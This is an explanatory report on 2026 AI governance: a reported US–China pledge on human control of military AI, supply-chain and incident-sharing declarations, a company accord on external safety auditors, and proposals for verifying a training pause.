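After the talks, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Because nobody had published the promise's wording, it would be hard to ask either government to prove that it had kept it.

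Other declarations that month had different aims. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes a declaration by ten countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. Such cooperation might one day help inspectors track chips, but that was not its purpose. A French-led statement, which several governments and AI companies endorsed, promised to share more information and give early warning of serious incidents. It is not binding, and in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, a Canadian legal scholar said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

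Six American companies have gone somewhat further towards outside checks. In an accord with the White House, they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord covers the companies' own controls and does not require the United States to show anything to another country.

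Trump has said that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Nautilus reports that neither Washington nor Beijing has been willing to slow the technology through regulation. If they changed their minds soon, they would have to do without most of the monitoring equipment that researchers have proposed. David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. His forum post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, says he is not an expert. An innocent state would find it far easier to show that its declared data centres were off than to show what they had been computing, but it would lose the use of them.
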